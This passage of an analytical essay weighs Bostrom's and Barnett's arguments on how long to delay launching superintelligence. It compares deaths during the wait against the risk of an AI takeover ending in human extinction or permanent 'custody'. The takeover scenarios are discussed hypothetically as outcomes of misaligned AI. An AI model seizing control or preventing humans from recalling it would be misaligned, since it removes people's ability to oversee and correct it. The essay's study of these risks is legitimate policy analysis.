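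Barnett's comparison also leaves out custody. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction and the rest in custody, and a delay makes both less likely in the same proportion, then lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point also lowers the risk of custody by three. Custody would deprive people of nearly all of a 1,400-year future. A ten-year delay therefore has to lower the risk of extinction by only about two points to make up for 620 million deaths, rather than the roughly 7.5 points needed when only extinction is counted.

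So the argument depends on how much safer a delay would make AI. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that waiting would barely reduce it, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use rather than through pauses. That comparison is less reassuring about takeover than about failures that people can survive and correct, since people in custody could not recall the AI and release a better version.

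### Waiting for their own sake

A delay can also save the lives of people alive today. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching at once gives an average of 700 years of life. Under Bostrom's formula, waiting 9.4 years raises the average to about 910, even though a fifth of the population dies in the meantime. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by five percentage points while 2.5% of people die. After 9.4 years, another year would lower the risk by only about two points, too little to make up for the deaths.

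How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. In Bostrom's tables, with a 50% starting risk and a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 29 years if the risk falls by 1% of its value each year, 11 years if it falls by 10%, and about four years if it falls by 50%. If safety never improves, it is best never to launch. With a starting risk of 1%, it is best to launch immediately at nearly every rate of progress.

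Adding custody shortens the best wait for the same reason that it raises the cut-off. If half of people survive a failure at a weight of 0.8, the best wait of 9.4 years in the undiscounted example falls by about six weeks. If success gives only 60 years of life, the best wait falls from 19.5 years to 16.6. If the AI gives survivors 1,400 years of life, even certain failure is better than never launching superintelligence, but it is still best to wait four and a half years.

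The model probably overstates how many people would die during the wait. It gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so that the average person has 40 years left. On that assumption, about 207 million people would die each year, more than three times the actual number. The actual number is lower because most people die in old age and the world's population is still fairly young. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, the best wait in the 50% example would be roughly 20 years instead of nine, or somewhat less because the people now alive will die at higher rates as they age.

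For an 85-year-old, though, the actual risk is much higher than one in 40, and waiting 20 years would almost certainly mean missing whatever superintelligence might offer. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that people who are old, ill or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Ordinary medical progress would lower everyone's risk of dying while they wait for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than they would now face in ten. Online critics complained that Bostrom did not estimate how likely such a treatment is, even though it would change the answer so much. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which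 was one more reason to pause late rather than early.

A late pause has another advantage in Bostrom's model. Once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can test it directly and use its abilities to help make it safe, so a few months of safety work at that stage may reduce the risk more than years of earlier work. But a pause might push development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

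Barnett also suggests that preventing a takeover today may only postpone the day when humans lose control, which would make little difference over billions of years. Postponement can be enough for a presentist, because if humans kept control for another century, almost everyone alive in 2026 would live out an ordinary life without entering custody. If an aligned AI had given them 1,400 years of life, however, that century would protect only the first fourteenth of it.
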